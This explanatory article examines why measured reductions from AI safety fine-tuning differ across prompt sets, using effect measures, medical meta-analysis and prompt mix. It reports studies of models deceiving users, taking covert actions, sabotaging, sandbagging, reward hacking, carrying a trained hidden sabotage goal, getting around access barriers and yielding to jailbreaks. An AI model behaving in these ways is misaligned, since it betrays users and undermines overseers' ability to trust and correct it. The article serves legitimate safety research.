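# Why the measured effect of safety fine-tuning varies so much between sets of prompts

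## What a safety fine-tuning effect is, and how far reported effects differ

Safety fine-tuning is further training that developers give a language model to make some unwanted behavior rarer. The behavior might be explaining how to commit a crime, flattering a user, or claiming to have finished work that the model never did. The effect of the training is the change in how often the behavior appears on a set of test prompts, and it depends a great deal on which prompts are in the set. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the same training method cut misbehavior about thirtyfold on one collection of tests and a little over twofold on another.

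A language model is a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the text so far into probabilities for the next word. Fine-tuning slightly adjusts these weights rather than adding a rule that the program looks up before responding, so a change made with one kind of prompt is not guaranteed to carry over fully to another.

Developers do safety fine-tuning in two main ways. In imitation, they collect good responses and adjust the model's weights until it tends to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more probable. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives two examples of reinforcement learning. To reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the company scored the model's responses to realistic conversations and used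 the scores as rewards. To reduce false claims of success, it gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, some with broken tools, and rewarded it for reporting that it could not finish them.

### From a prompt to a rate

In this field, a prompt is everything the model receives before it responds: the user's message, any earlier conversation, the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) and the tools it may use. A prompt distribution is the population of prompts that a tester samples from. Before releasing a model, developers mostly test it on prompts written or chosen because they are likely to produce failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues instead sampled user turns uniformly from past ChatGPT conversations, so common requests appear more often than unusual ones.

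The rate of unwanted outputs can be very low in ordinary conversations. OpenAI estimated that about 47 in 100,000 outputs from GPT-5.4 Thinking would violate its harassment policy. On prompts chosen to elicit unwanted outputs, the company has reported rates above 50% for other models and other behaviors.

Measuring a model's rate of unwanted responses on a prompt distribution takes four steps. The tester draws prompts, the model responds to them, a grader decides whether each response is unwanted, and the tester divides the number of unwanted responses by the total. For example, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, gave each model 1,840 unsafe requests from four benchmarks and reported the share of responses flagged as unsafe by Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta. They had fine-tuned their models on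 ordinary tasks such as school mathematics, not for safety, but the measurement works the same way.

Generation is partly random, so one prompt can produce a good response on the first try and a bad one on the second. The grader, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, also makes errors. For example, some of the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions answered unsafe requests with single letters, and Llama Guard labeled many of those letters unsafe. The definition of the behavior being measured matters as much as these errors. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that it adopted a stricter definition of deception for one impossible coding task. The measured rate on that task fell from 57% to 2.1%, with no change to the model.

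Three quantities are enough to describe most results. The baseline rate is how often a comparison model without the safety training shows the behavior on a given prompt distribution. The absolute reduction is the baseline rate minus the rate after training, in percentage points. The reduction factor is the baseline rate divided by the rate after training. Suppose a model misbehaves on 100 of 1,000 prompts before training and on 10 afterwards. The baseline rate is 10%, the absolute reduction is 9 points and the reduction factor is 10. Now suppose that on another 1,000 prompts the same training lowers the count from 400 to 200. The absolute reduction is 20 points, more than twice as large, but the reduction factor is only 2.

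Companies often announce a percentage reduction in failures instead. A 50% reduction is a factor of 2, an 80% reduction is a factor of 5, and a 90% reduction is a factor of 10.

### OpenAI's training against covert actions

The thirtyfold result comes from a joint project by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, which is when an AI system pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. Scheming itself is hard to observe, so the researchers counted covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They worked with two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which write out a chain of thought before they respond.

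Their method was deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall a written policy and reason about it before acting. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the general technique as starting with imitation, in which the model learns from example prompts paired with both a chain of reasoning and a final answer. OpenAI used a short anti-scheming specification as the policy. Its first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Other rules require the model to report violations, to assume a violation when in doubt, and to refuse and escalate openly if it cannot comply.

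Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes training on a single type of covert behavior, secretly breaking rules when there is an incentive to do so. The tests were much broader, with 26 evaluations and more than 180 environments in total, which different researchers had built independently with different methods. They included sabotage, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), in settings from software engineering to corporate work and game-theoretic problems. The testers never told a model to act covertly, but they put it in situations where covert action would help it reach some goal. The baseline rates were also measured under this incentive.

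On these tests, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, which OpenAI summarized as a reduction of about thirty times. These factors are imprecise because the small rates are rounded to one decimal place. The 0.4% could be anything from 0.35% to 0.45%, which puts o3's factor between about 29 and 37. Rounding can't account for the difference between a thirtyfold change and a twofold one.

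Apollo Research still found rare cases in which a trained model acted covertly without considering the specification, and others in which it considered the rules and broke them anyway. When the researchers gave the trained o4-mini further training in skills such as coding, its rate of covert action rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. This increase lowers the reduction factor from 29 to 11, but it lowers the absolute reduction only from 8.4 percentage points to 7.9.

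In a separate experiment, they first trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then applied the anti-scheming training. The resulting model followed the anti-scheming rules consistently until red-teamers, who deliberately search for prompts that cause failures, found cases where it still broke them to pursue that goal.

OpenAI then tested the anti-scheming training on its internal Chat Deception evaluation, which consists of conversations it calls representative of real ChatGPT use. These conversations include realistic occasions for deception but no elaborate scheming scenarios. For example, a model asked to improve some code may say it has done so when it has not. The training reduced deception on this evaluation from 31.4% to 14.2%.

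| Test | Before training | After training | Absolute reduction | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 12.6 points | 32.5 |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 8.4 points | 29 |
| Chat Deception | 31.4% | 14.2% | 17.2 points | 2.2 |

The chat result is by far the weakest of the three by reduction factor, but the strongest by absolute reduction. o3 started at 13% on the covert-action tests, so no training could have produced a drop of 17.2 points there. A thirtyfold reduction on Chat Deception would have left about 1% of responses deceptive, but roughly one in seven were still deceptive after training.

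OpenAI warns that Chat Deception uses a different methodology and that its result is not directly comparable with the others. It also says that it does not yet fully understand why the reduction was not larger, but that the models' awareness of being evaluated is one possible factor. The two measurements differ in the behavior measured, the setting, the scoring method and the baseline rate. The twofold figure is therefore not a failed replication of the thirtyfold one, and comparing them cannot show which difference matters most.

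Rates can also differ widely between sets of conversations that are both called representative. The *GPT-5 System Card*, published a month earlier, reports that an automated monitor reading o3's chain of thought flagged deception in about 4.8% of its responses to conversations that OpenAI also called representative of production, far below 31.4%. Part of the gap may come from the model, since OpenAI's announcement does not say whether the chat figures are for o3 or o4-mini. More of it probably comes from which conversations went into each set and what each grader counted as deception.

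### The same spread in other results

As in the anti-scheming study, the measured effect varies between sets of prompts in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It compares GPT-5 before and after an October 2025 update meant to improve its responses to users in distress, both in real traffic and on test sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations each. OpenAI reports compliance rates for the tests (for example, 27% rising to 92% for severe mental health symptoms). The table converts these to rates of undesired responses and shows the factors beside those for real traffic.

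| Subject | Undesired responses on hard tests | Absolute reduction on tests | Factor on tests | Factor in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% to 8% | 65 points | 9.1 | 2.9 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 14 points | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 3% | 47 points | 16.7 | 5 |

For two of the three subjects, the factor by which undesired responses fell is more than three times as large on the hard tests as in real traffic. For self-harm the two factors are nearly equal, though OpenAI attributes the traffic figure to additional safeguards as well as the improved model. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to draw undesired responses, and it says the error rates on them do not represent average traffic. It does not say the same about the size of the improvement, which is the figure readers are most likely to apply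 to real use.

The measured effect also depends on the comparison model. Clinicians found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, an older model, or a factor of only 1.6 to 2.1.

Comparisons between successive models vary similarly across sets of prompts. They are weaker evidence about safety fine-tuning, because a new model differs from its predecessor in much more than its safety training, but they still show how the results for one pair of models change with the prompts. From o3 to the reasoning version of GPT-5, deception fell from 47% to 17% (a factor of 2.8) on coding tasks with an insurmountable obstacle, from 61% to 11% (a factor of 5.5) on browsing tasks with broken tools, and from 87% to 9% (a factor of 9.7) on questions about images that the testers had removed. On the representative conversations, it fell from 4.8% to 2.1% (a factor of 2.3).

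OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the same pattern in newer models that use tools. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to get around a warning or an access barrier in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. On very hard hacking exercises with a forbidden shortcut planted nearby, Sol attacked the shortcut 55.4% of the time and Astra never did, so the reduction factor is not finite. When OpenAI simulated Astra's deployment on its own employees' coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for more serious misbehavior, a factor of roughly 2.

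One comparison in the same document changes little besides the prompt. OpenAI ran both models on simulated office work and counted misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases and leaked data. The rate fell from 18.8% with Sol, the older model, to 3.4% with Astra, a factor of 5.5. OpenAI then added to the prompt a confirmation policy that tells the model when to stop and ask the user. Ordinary users get this policy by default. With it, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, a factor of 2.7, so the added instructions halved the apparent improvement. The policy helped Sol a great deal and Astra hardly at all, perhaps because Astra's training had already taught it much of what the policy requires.

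Measured effects are sometimes similar across sets of prompts. The *GPT-5 System Card* reports that the score on a sycophancy test fell from 0.145 with GPT-4o to 0.052 with GPT-5's faster, non-reasoning version, a factor of 2.8. In early trials on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, factors of 3.2 and 4. These figures may be close because the test prompts resembled ordinary traffic.

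The first candidate explanations for the spread are the arithmetic effects of baseline rates and the choice of effect measure. The next are the mix and selection of prompts, and variation from sampling, graders and training runs. The rest are the distance between training and test prompts, then answer format, conversation and tool use, and finally the model's recognition of tests.

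## Baseline rates and the choice of effect measure

Part of the spread in reported effects may come from how the effect is calculated. Training can have the same effect on two sets of prompts by one reasonable measure and still cut failures sevenfold on one set and by only a quarter on the other, because the baseline rates differ. How much of the spread this explains depends on the measure, and medical statisticians have argued about which one to use since at least the 1950s.

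### Four measures of the same change

Let p₀ be the baseline rate and p₁ the rate after training. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A failure rate of 20% therefore means odds of 0.25, or one failure for every four acceptable responses.

| Measure | Formula | What must stay constant for the measure to carry over to new prompts |
|---|---|---|
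| Absolute reduction | p₀ − p₁ | The number of failures removed per 100 responses |
| Reduction factor | p₀ / p₁ | The share of failures removed |
| Odds ratio | [p₀/(1 − p₀)] / [p₁/(1 − p₁)] | The number by which training divides the odds |
| Log-odds shift | ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] − ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] | The amount that training subtracts from the log-odds |

The log-odds shift is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, so if either is constant, the other is too. Medical papers normally divide the treated group's risk or odds by the untreated group's, so a helpful treatment has a ratio below 1. Their risk ratio is the reciprocal of the reduction factor, so a risk ratio of 0.1 is a reduction factor of 10.

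Each measure gives a different prediction for new prompts. Suppose training lowers a failure rate from 10% to 1%, which is a reduction of 9 points, a factor of 10 and an odds ratio of 11. On prompts with a baseline of 40%, the same absolute reduction would leave 31%, the same factor would leave 4%, and the same odds ratio would leave 5.7%. On prompts with a baseline of 4%, subtracting 9 points gives a negative rate. *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (2016) lists such impossible predictions among the drawbacks of assuming a constant risk difference or risk ratio.

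A factor also depends on whether the tester counts bad responses or good ones. In the same example, good responses rose from 90% to 99%, a factor of 1.1. If that factor carried over to the prompts with a 40% baseline, good responses would rise from 60% to 66%, leaving 34% bad rather than 4%. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) quotes a 1958 article by Sheps on the choice of "whether we shall count the failures or the successes". The odds ratio avoids this problem because swapping good and bad only inverts it. It is also the product of the two factors, here 10 × 1.1 = 11.

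Which measure stays constant depends on how an intervention works. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) describes conditions under which the risk ratio would stay constant. Suppose a drug works only in people with some biological trait, and the trait is equally common at every level of risk. The drug then prevents a fixed share of the cases that would have occurred. For interventions that cause harm, the corresponding constant is the ratio of survival rates. Colnet and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, in which one bullet in six chambers multiplies everyone's chance of survival by five sixths, however ill they already were.

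The way language models compute probabilities gives a reason to measure the effect as a shift in log-odds. A model computes a score for every possible next word, exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total to get probabilities. If training lowers one word's score by 2 and leaves the others unchanged, the log-odds of that word fall by 2, whatever they were before. But a failure such as deception usually depends on many words, often including a chain of thought, so its rate may not move the same way.

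The next table applies a log-odds shift of 2, which is an odds ratio of 7.4, to three baselines.

| Baseline rate | Rate after training | Absolute reduction | Reduction factor | Factor of increase in good responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14% | 0.9 points | 7.3 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 11.9% | 38 points | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 72% | 23 points | 1.3 | 5.6 |

If the odds ratio R is constant, the reduction factor equals R − p₀(R − 1), where p₀ is the baseline rate. The factor is close to R at low baselines and falls linearly to 1 as the baseline approaches 100%. This is why *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* treats the two ratios as roughly equal when both rates are below about 10%. The absolute reduction is largest at an intermediate baseline. For a log-odds shift of 2, it peaks at 46 percentage points when the baseline is 73%. This training therefore appears to have worked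 best on the 1% set when measured by the reduction factor, but on the 50% set when measured in percentage points.

### How much baseline rates explain

The log-odds shifts below come from published rates. The first three rows are from OpenAI's anti-scheming training, and the others are from the hard tests of its October 2025 update for users in distress.

| Test | Rate before and after | Reduction factor | Log-odds shift |
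|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% to 0.4% | 32.5 | 3.6 |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% to 0.3% | 29 | 3.5 |
| Chat Deception | 31.4% to 14.2% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% to 8% | 9.1 | 3.4 |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 3% | 16.7 | 3.5 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 2.6 | 1.1 |

Chat Deception had a higher baseline than the covert-action tests, so a slightly smaller factor was to be expected. A shift of 3.6 from a baseline of 31.4% would have cut deceptive responses by a factor of 26, to about 1%, but 14.2% of responses were still deceptive. The baseline would have to be about 97% for the same shift to produce a factor as low as 2.2. Baseline rates therefore explain very little of the gap between the thirtyfold and twofold results, and some other difference between the tests must account for the rest.

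Oddly, the absolute reduction, which is the crudest measure, gives the best prediction here. Subtracting o3's 12.6 points from 31.4% gives 18.8%, which is much closer to the observed 14.2% than the prediction of 1% is. One close match is weak evidence that absolute reductions carry over between tests, especially tests with different methodologies.

The update for users in distress supports the baseline explanation better. The factor was 9.1 for psychosis and mania conversations and 16.7 for emotional reliance, but the log-odds shifts were similar, at 3.4 and 3.5. The psychosis and mania conversations had a higher baseline, and the emotional reliance shift would have given them a factor of 9.5, close to the actual one. The self-harm result does not fit this explanation, because its baseline was the lowest of the three and the same shift would have given the largest factor, about 25, whereas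 the actual factor was 2.6.

Changing to log-odds can also widen the spread of measured effects. In the *GPT-5 System Card*, deception fell from o3 to GPT-5 by a factor that grew with o3's rate, from 2.3 at the lowest baseline to 9.7 at the highest. With a constant odds ratio, the factor would have shrunk as the baseline rose. The odds ratios range from 2.4 to 68, so the log-odds shifts vary even more than the factors. These tests covered different types of deception, so there was no strong reason to expect a common effect.

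The simulated office work in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* is a cleaner comparison, because only the prompt changed. Adding the confirmation policy lowered the older model's rate and halved the ratio between the two models' rates. If the odds ratio had stayed constant, the lower baseline would have raised the ratio of rates slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1. The log-odds difference fell from 1.9 to 1.0, so the policy narrowed the gap between the models on this measure too.

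### Floors, ceilings and zero counts

If a model already fails on only 1% of prompts, no training can improve the result by more than one percentage point. Training can still reduce the failure rate by a large factor, but a tester needs many prompts to measure it. Suppose a model fails on 5 of 1,000 prompts, and training then cuts the true rate tenfold, to 0.05%. The expected number of failures in the next 1,000 responses is 0.5, but the actual number must be whole, so the tester can never observe the true factor of 10. About 61% of the time there will be no failures, which makes the measured factor infinite. About 30% of the time there will be one failure and a factor of 5, and in most of the remaining cases there will be two failures and a factor of 2.5.

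A baseline near 100% has the opposite effect on the factor, which stays close to 1 unless training removes a large share of the failures. A drop from 95% to 72% is a factor of only 1.3, even though good responses become more than five times as common. The odds ratio doesn't help when the baseline is exactly 0% or 100%. As *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* points out, anyone who applies an odds ratio from elsewhere to such a population must conclude that the intervention does nothing.

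Ratios become unstable when counts are small, even if none are zero. Tran and Guolo (2025), in *Modeling the Role of Baseline Risk and Additional Study‐Level Covariates in Meta‐Analysis*, give the usual formula for the squared standard error of an observed log-odds as 1 divided by the number of events, plus 1 divided by the number of non-events. With 10 failures in 1,000 responses before training and 1 in 1,000 after, the estimated odds ratio is about 10, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 79. With ten times as many responses and the same rates, the interval narrows to between 5.3 and 19. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller failure count, so the more training reduces failures, the less precisely the odds ratio can be estimated from the same number of responses.

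Zero counts are commonly handled by smoothing, which adds a small amount to every count. In their forecasts of misbehavior in ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues used Jeffreys smoothing, which estimates the failure rate from K failures in N responses as (K + ½)/(N + 1). Zero failures in 1,000 responses then give a rate of 0.05%, which makes the factor finite.

When the trained model never fails, the smoothed factor grows with the size of the test, even if the baseline failure rate stays the same. If both models give the same number of responses, the factor is 2K + 1, where K is the number of failures at baseline. In OpenAI's hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra never attacked the forbidden shortcut, and its predecessor did so 55.4% of the time. At those rates, the smoothed factor would be 73 with 65 runs per model and 555 with 500.

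Williams and colleagues smoothed only their descriptive comparisons. For their formal tests, they used the raw counts and scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of failures, which works even when that number is zero. For rare events, medical statisticians can also use the Peto odds ratio, which needs no correction for zeros. But it is a poor choice for measuring thirtyfold reductions, because it works well when effects are small and can otherwise give biased answers, according to Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane's medical reviews.

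### What medical trials show about baseline risk

Medicine has far more data on this question than AI safety does, because researchers often run many trials of one treatment in populations with different baseline risks. A meta-analysis combines the results of such trials, and it is easier to justify when the chosen effect measure is similar across them.

In an example from Colnet and colleagues, drugs for high blood pressure cut the five-year risk of stroke from 20% to 12% in a group at moderate risk, and from 1.5% to 0.9% in a group at mild risk. The risk ratio is 0.6 in both groups, and the odds ratios are close, at 0.55 and 0.60, but the absolute reductions are 8 and 0.6 percentage points. Doctors would need to treat 13 people in the first group to prevent one stroke, and 167 in the second.

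*Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis* (2002) compared effect measures across 551 systematic reviews. On average, the risk ratio and odds ratio were equally consistent, and both were more consistent than the risk difference. In a further 114 meta-analyses, treatments meant to prevent a bad outcome had the largest absolute benefit where baseline risk was highest, as a constant risk ratio would imply.

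In *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on 64,929 Cochrane meta-analyses. They used I², the percentage of the variation between trials due to real differences rather than sampling error. I² was higher for the risk difference than for the ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses, and lower in 10% to 15%. They call this supporting evidence only, because I² is very uncertain when trials are few or events are rare.

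Deeks and colleagues advise reviewers to combine trials using a risk ratio or an odds ratio, then convert the result into an absolute reduction at a stated baseline. They also warn against trying several measures and keeping the one that looks most consistent, which can make the combined estimate look more precise than it is. Researchers who compare a safety intervention across prompt sets may be tempted to do the same.

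Researchers disagree more about which of the two ratios to use. In *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers should stop using the risk ratio. They showed that if the odds ratio is constant, the risk ratio must move toward 1 as the outcome becomes more common. In data from 140,620 trials, they found no association between odds ratios and how common the outcome was.

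Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Is OR "portable" in meta-analysis?*, objected that pooling trials of unrelated treatments could hide a relationship that exists for each treatment. They examined 40,243 meta-analyses separately and found that the odds ratio usually fell as baseline risk rose. In nearly half of them, the correlation was above 0.5 or below −0.5. They also argued that odds ratios mislead readers when risks are near 100%, where a rise from 96% to 99.5% gives an odds ratio of about 8.

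Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2022), in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk*, replied that misreading is a trivial problem compared with the risk ratio's dependence on baseline risk. Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021) had already published a second critique, *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, in which they argued that the case for the odds ratio is circular because it starts from a model in which the odds ratio is constant. From 20,198 meta-analyses they concluded that neither ratio is universally portable, and that researchers should report how effects vary with baseline risk. Their criticism of the 2020 derivation as circular is fair, because the derivation shows what follows if odds ratios are constant but does not show that they are.

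Odds ratios also do not average in the ordinary way. Campbell and Jansen (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, imagine a treatment for lung disease that lowers the log-odds by exactly 0.5 in smokers, whose baseline risk is 50%, and in non-smokers, whose risk is 12%. In a trial with equal numbers of each, the overall log-odds fall by only 0.425. This property, called non-collapsibility, makes a constant effect look weaker in mixed populations, including test sets that mix easy and hard prompts. Campbell and Jansen expect the distortion to be small in most medical meta-analyses, but larger when baseline risks within a trial differ widely.

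For safety fine-tuning, the choice between a constant risk ratio and a constant odds ratio matters mainly at high baselines. If o3's reduction in covert actions carried over to a baseline of 31.4%, about 1% would remain under either assumption. At a baseline of 90%, a constant risk ratio would leave 2.8% and a constant odds ratio 19.5%. The medical evidence doesn't show which of these predictions is better. It does give some reason to expect ratios to carry over better than percentage points, though trials in one meta-analysis usually resemble each other more than a sabotage test resembles a chat about code.

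### Why plots of effect against baseline mislead

Plotting each test set's improvement against its measured baseline can show a trend that is due only to chance, because the measured baseline is also used to calculate the improvement. Suppose that a model's true failure rate is 20% before training and 5% after on every test set, and that each set has 100 prompts. By chance, the untrained model fails 24 times on one set and 16 times on another. If the trained model fails 5 times on each, the measured failure rates fall by 19 and 11 percentage points, or by factors of 4.8 and 3.2. The training seems to work better on the set with the higher baseline, even though its true effect is the same on both.

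Measurement error alone can produce a strong correlation between measured baseline and measured improvement. If the true baseline and the true effect are the same everywhere, and the before and after measurements have independent errors of equal size, the expected correlation is about 0.7. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, derive the same kind of relationship for continuous scores such as blood pressure. Plotting the treated rate against the untreated rate is a popular alternative, but Sharp, Thompson and Altman (*BMJ*, 1996) warned that it is also biased in most circumstances.

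This artifact weakens the 2020 evidence against the odds ratio. When chance raises the measured risk in a trial's control group, it also lowers the odds ratio, so noise alone would produce the mostly negative correlations that Xiao and colleagues found. Many of the correlations may also be strong by chance, because their analysis included meta-analyses with as few as three trials. With three trials, even unrelated numbers give a rank correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 a third of the time. In their more careful case study, of a headache drug, they used a model that allows for noise and still found a strong negative correlation, but that study covers only one treatment.

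The standard correction is to model the true rates behind the observed ones. In the version that Tran and Guolo describe, the true log-odds after treatment equal a + b × (the true log-odds before treatment), plus some variation between studies. If b is 1, the average log-odds shift is the same at every baseline. If b is below 1, the shift becomes more negative as the baseline rises. The model treats the observed counts as noisy measurements of these true values, and the analyst estimates a, b and the between-study variation together.

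Fitting a straight line to the observed log-odds instead pulls b toward zero. If the true baselines have a variance of 1 and the measurement errors a variance of 0.25, a true b of 1 is estimated as 0.8, so a constant shift appears to grow with the baseline. An equivalent correction treats the baseline and the effect as correlated quantities that vary between studies. *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* applies this correction to a set of heart-attack trials and estimates a correlation of −0.77 between the baseline log-odds and the log odds ratio.

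These models need data that safety papers rarely have. Deeks and colleagues say that most Cochrane reviews include too few studies to investigate reliably why effects vary, and a paper with five or six prompt sets has the same problem. The usual models also assume that errors in the two groups are independent, which is reasonable when the groups consist of different patients. Developers often run both language models on the same prompts, so the two rates share some error, and the analysis has to account for it.

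Unlike doctors, testers of language models can measure the baseline twice. They can split each test set at random, using one half to estimate the baseline for the horizontal axis and the other to estimate the improvement. The errors in the two estimates are then independent, so chance no longer pushes the trend in one direction, although noise in the baseline will still make a real trend look flatter.

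## The mix of prompts and how they were selected

A model may fail on one prompt in a test set almost every time and on another once in a million tries, though the calculations so far assumed that it fails equally often on all of them. The baseline rate is the average over all the prompts in a set, so two sets with the same baseline rate can show very different effects of the same training. The way testers choose prompts can also distort the comparison, especially if they collect prompts on which an earlier model failed.

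### Elicitation probability

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled response to it shows a given behavior. They found that many prompts had probabilities above zero but below 1%, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) that seemed not to work. Much of the total risk often came from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and the researchers used these prompts to forecast failures in larger deployments.

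The direct way to estimate an elicitation probability is to give the model the same prompt many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this for five safety-trained models and 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They sampled 10,000 responses to each request, plus one "greedy" response, for which the model picks the most probable word at every step.

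| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Grader mistakes can inflate the last column. If a grader wrongly flagged one response in 10,000, the column would include 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful response. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that mistakes were rarer than this, at least on that model's responses.

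Small changes in wording can also affect how often a model responds harmfully. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without trying to make them more effective. The rewrites often shifted the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's probability rose from 0.02% with the original wording to 45% with the most harmful rewrite. A benchmark that words each request in only one way may therefore find or miss a model's weaknesses largely by luck.

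Measuring probabilities this small by repeated sampling takes many samples. Angell and colleagues instead sampled from a version of the model they had deliberately made less safe, then weighted each response by how much more or less probable it was under the original model. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

### How a few prompts can dominate a result

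Let pᵢ be the elicitation probability of prompt i before training and qᵢ its probability afterwards. If a set has n prompts, its expected rate is P = (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n before training and Q = (q₁ + … + qₙ)/n after. The absolute reduction can be written as

P − Q = (1/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − qᵢ/pᵢ).

Dividing both sides by P gives the relative reduction for the whole set:

1 − Q/P = Σ wᵢ(1 − qᵢ/pᵢ), where wᵢ = pᵢ/(p₁ + … + pₙ).

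The term 1 − qᵢ/pᵢ is the relative reduction on one prompt, so the overall reduction for the set is an average of these terms, weighted by each prompt's baseline probability. The formula leaves out prompts with a baseline probability of zero, and any new failures on those prompts make the overall reduction smaller.

Suppose a model fails 90% of the time on 10 prompts and 0.1% of the time on another 990. The 10 prompts account for 90% of the expected failures. Training that makes failures a hundred times rarer on the 990 prompts, but does nothing for the 10, reduces the overall failure rate by a factor of only 1.1. Training that makes failures ten times rarer on the 10 prompts and changes nothing else reduces it by a factor of 5.3.

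The mix of prompts can matter just as much when all the baselines are equal. In the next example, training lowers the failure rate from 40% to 2% on prompts of type A, but only from 40% to 36% on prompts of type B.

| Mix | Rate before training | Rate after training | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% A, 10% B | 40% | 5.4% | 7.4 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 40% | 19% | 2.1 |
| 10% A, 90% B | 40% | 32.6% | 1.2 |

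The model, the training and the baseline rate are the same in every row. Using odds ratios or percentage points would not remove the variation between rows, because the training affects the two types of prompt differently. In the first row, type B makes up a tenth of the prompts but two-thirds of the failures that remain after training.

A mix like this could explain why OpenAI's anti-scheming training reduced deception only twofold on its Chat Deception test. Suppose that 43% of the deceptive responses before training came from conversations that the training did not affect, and that deception in the other conversations fell by the factor of 32.5 that OpenAI measured for o3's covert actions. The overall rate would then fall from 31.4% to 14.2%, as OpenAI reported.

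### Differences between harm categories

Benchmarks often report results by category of harm, so readers can see some of the mix of prompts. The baseline rates of unsafe responses alone can differ more than tenfold between categories. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), models gave unsafe responses to 1.56% of non-jailbreak prompts about violent crimes and 20.31% of those about sexual content.

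Improvements also differ between categories. OpenAI publishes scores by category in its system cards, which are safety reports on new models. The next table shows the largest and smallest finite reduction factors in three of OpenAI's comparisons. The first, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), compares GPT-5.5 Instant with a May 2026 update to it. The second is from the GPT-5.2 system card, and the third is from the jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card.

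| Comparison | Category | Failure rate before and after | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant to its May update | Sexual content involving minors | 17.1% to 0.9% | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant to its May update | Self-harm | 15.6% to 12.5% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking | Emotional reliance | 21.5% to 4.5% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking | Sexual content | 7.3% to 6.0% | 1.2 |
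| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, jailbreaks | Biology, severe | 89.7% to 1.8% | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, jailbreaks | Cybersecurity | 41.0% to 8.5% | 4.8 |

The May update is close to a real case of types A and B, because its two categories started at nearly the same rate. If 90% of a test set came from the first category and 10% from the second, the factor would be 8.2. With the proportions reversed, it would be 1.4.

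The factor of 19 is imprecise, however. The rounded scores would fit a set of about 117 conversations, with 20 failures before the update and one after, so a second failure after the update would have halved the factor. Still, a drop from 20 failures to one would be very unlikely if the true factor were as low as it was for self-harm.

Safety training is only one of the differences between these models, and the same categories don't improve every time. The June update to GPT-5.5 Instant, the next in the series, halved the failure rate for self-harm to 6.3%, but the rate for sexual content involving minors rose again, to 6.1%.

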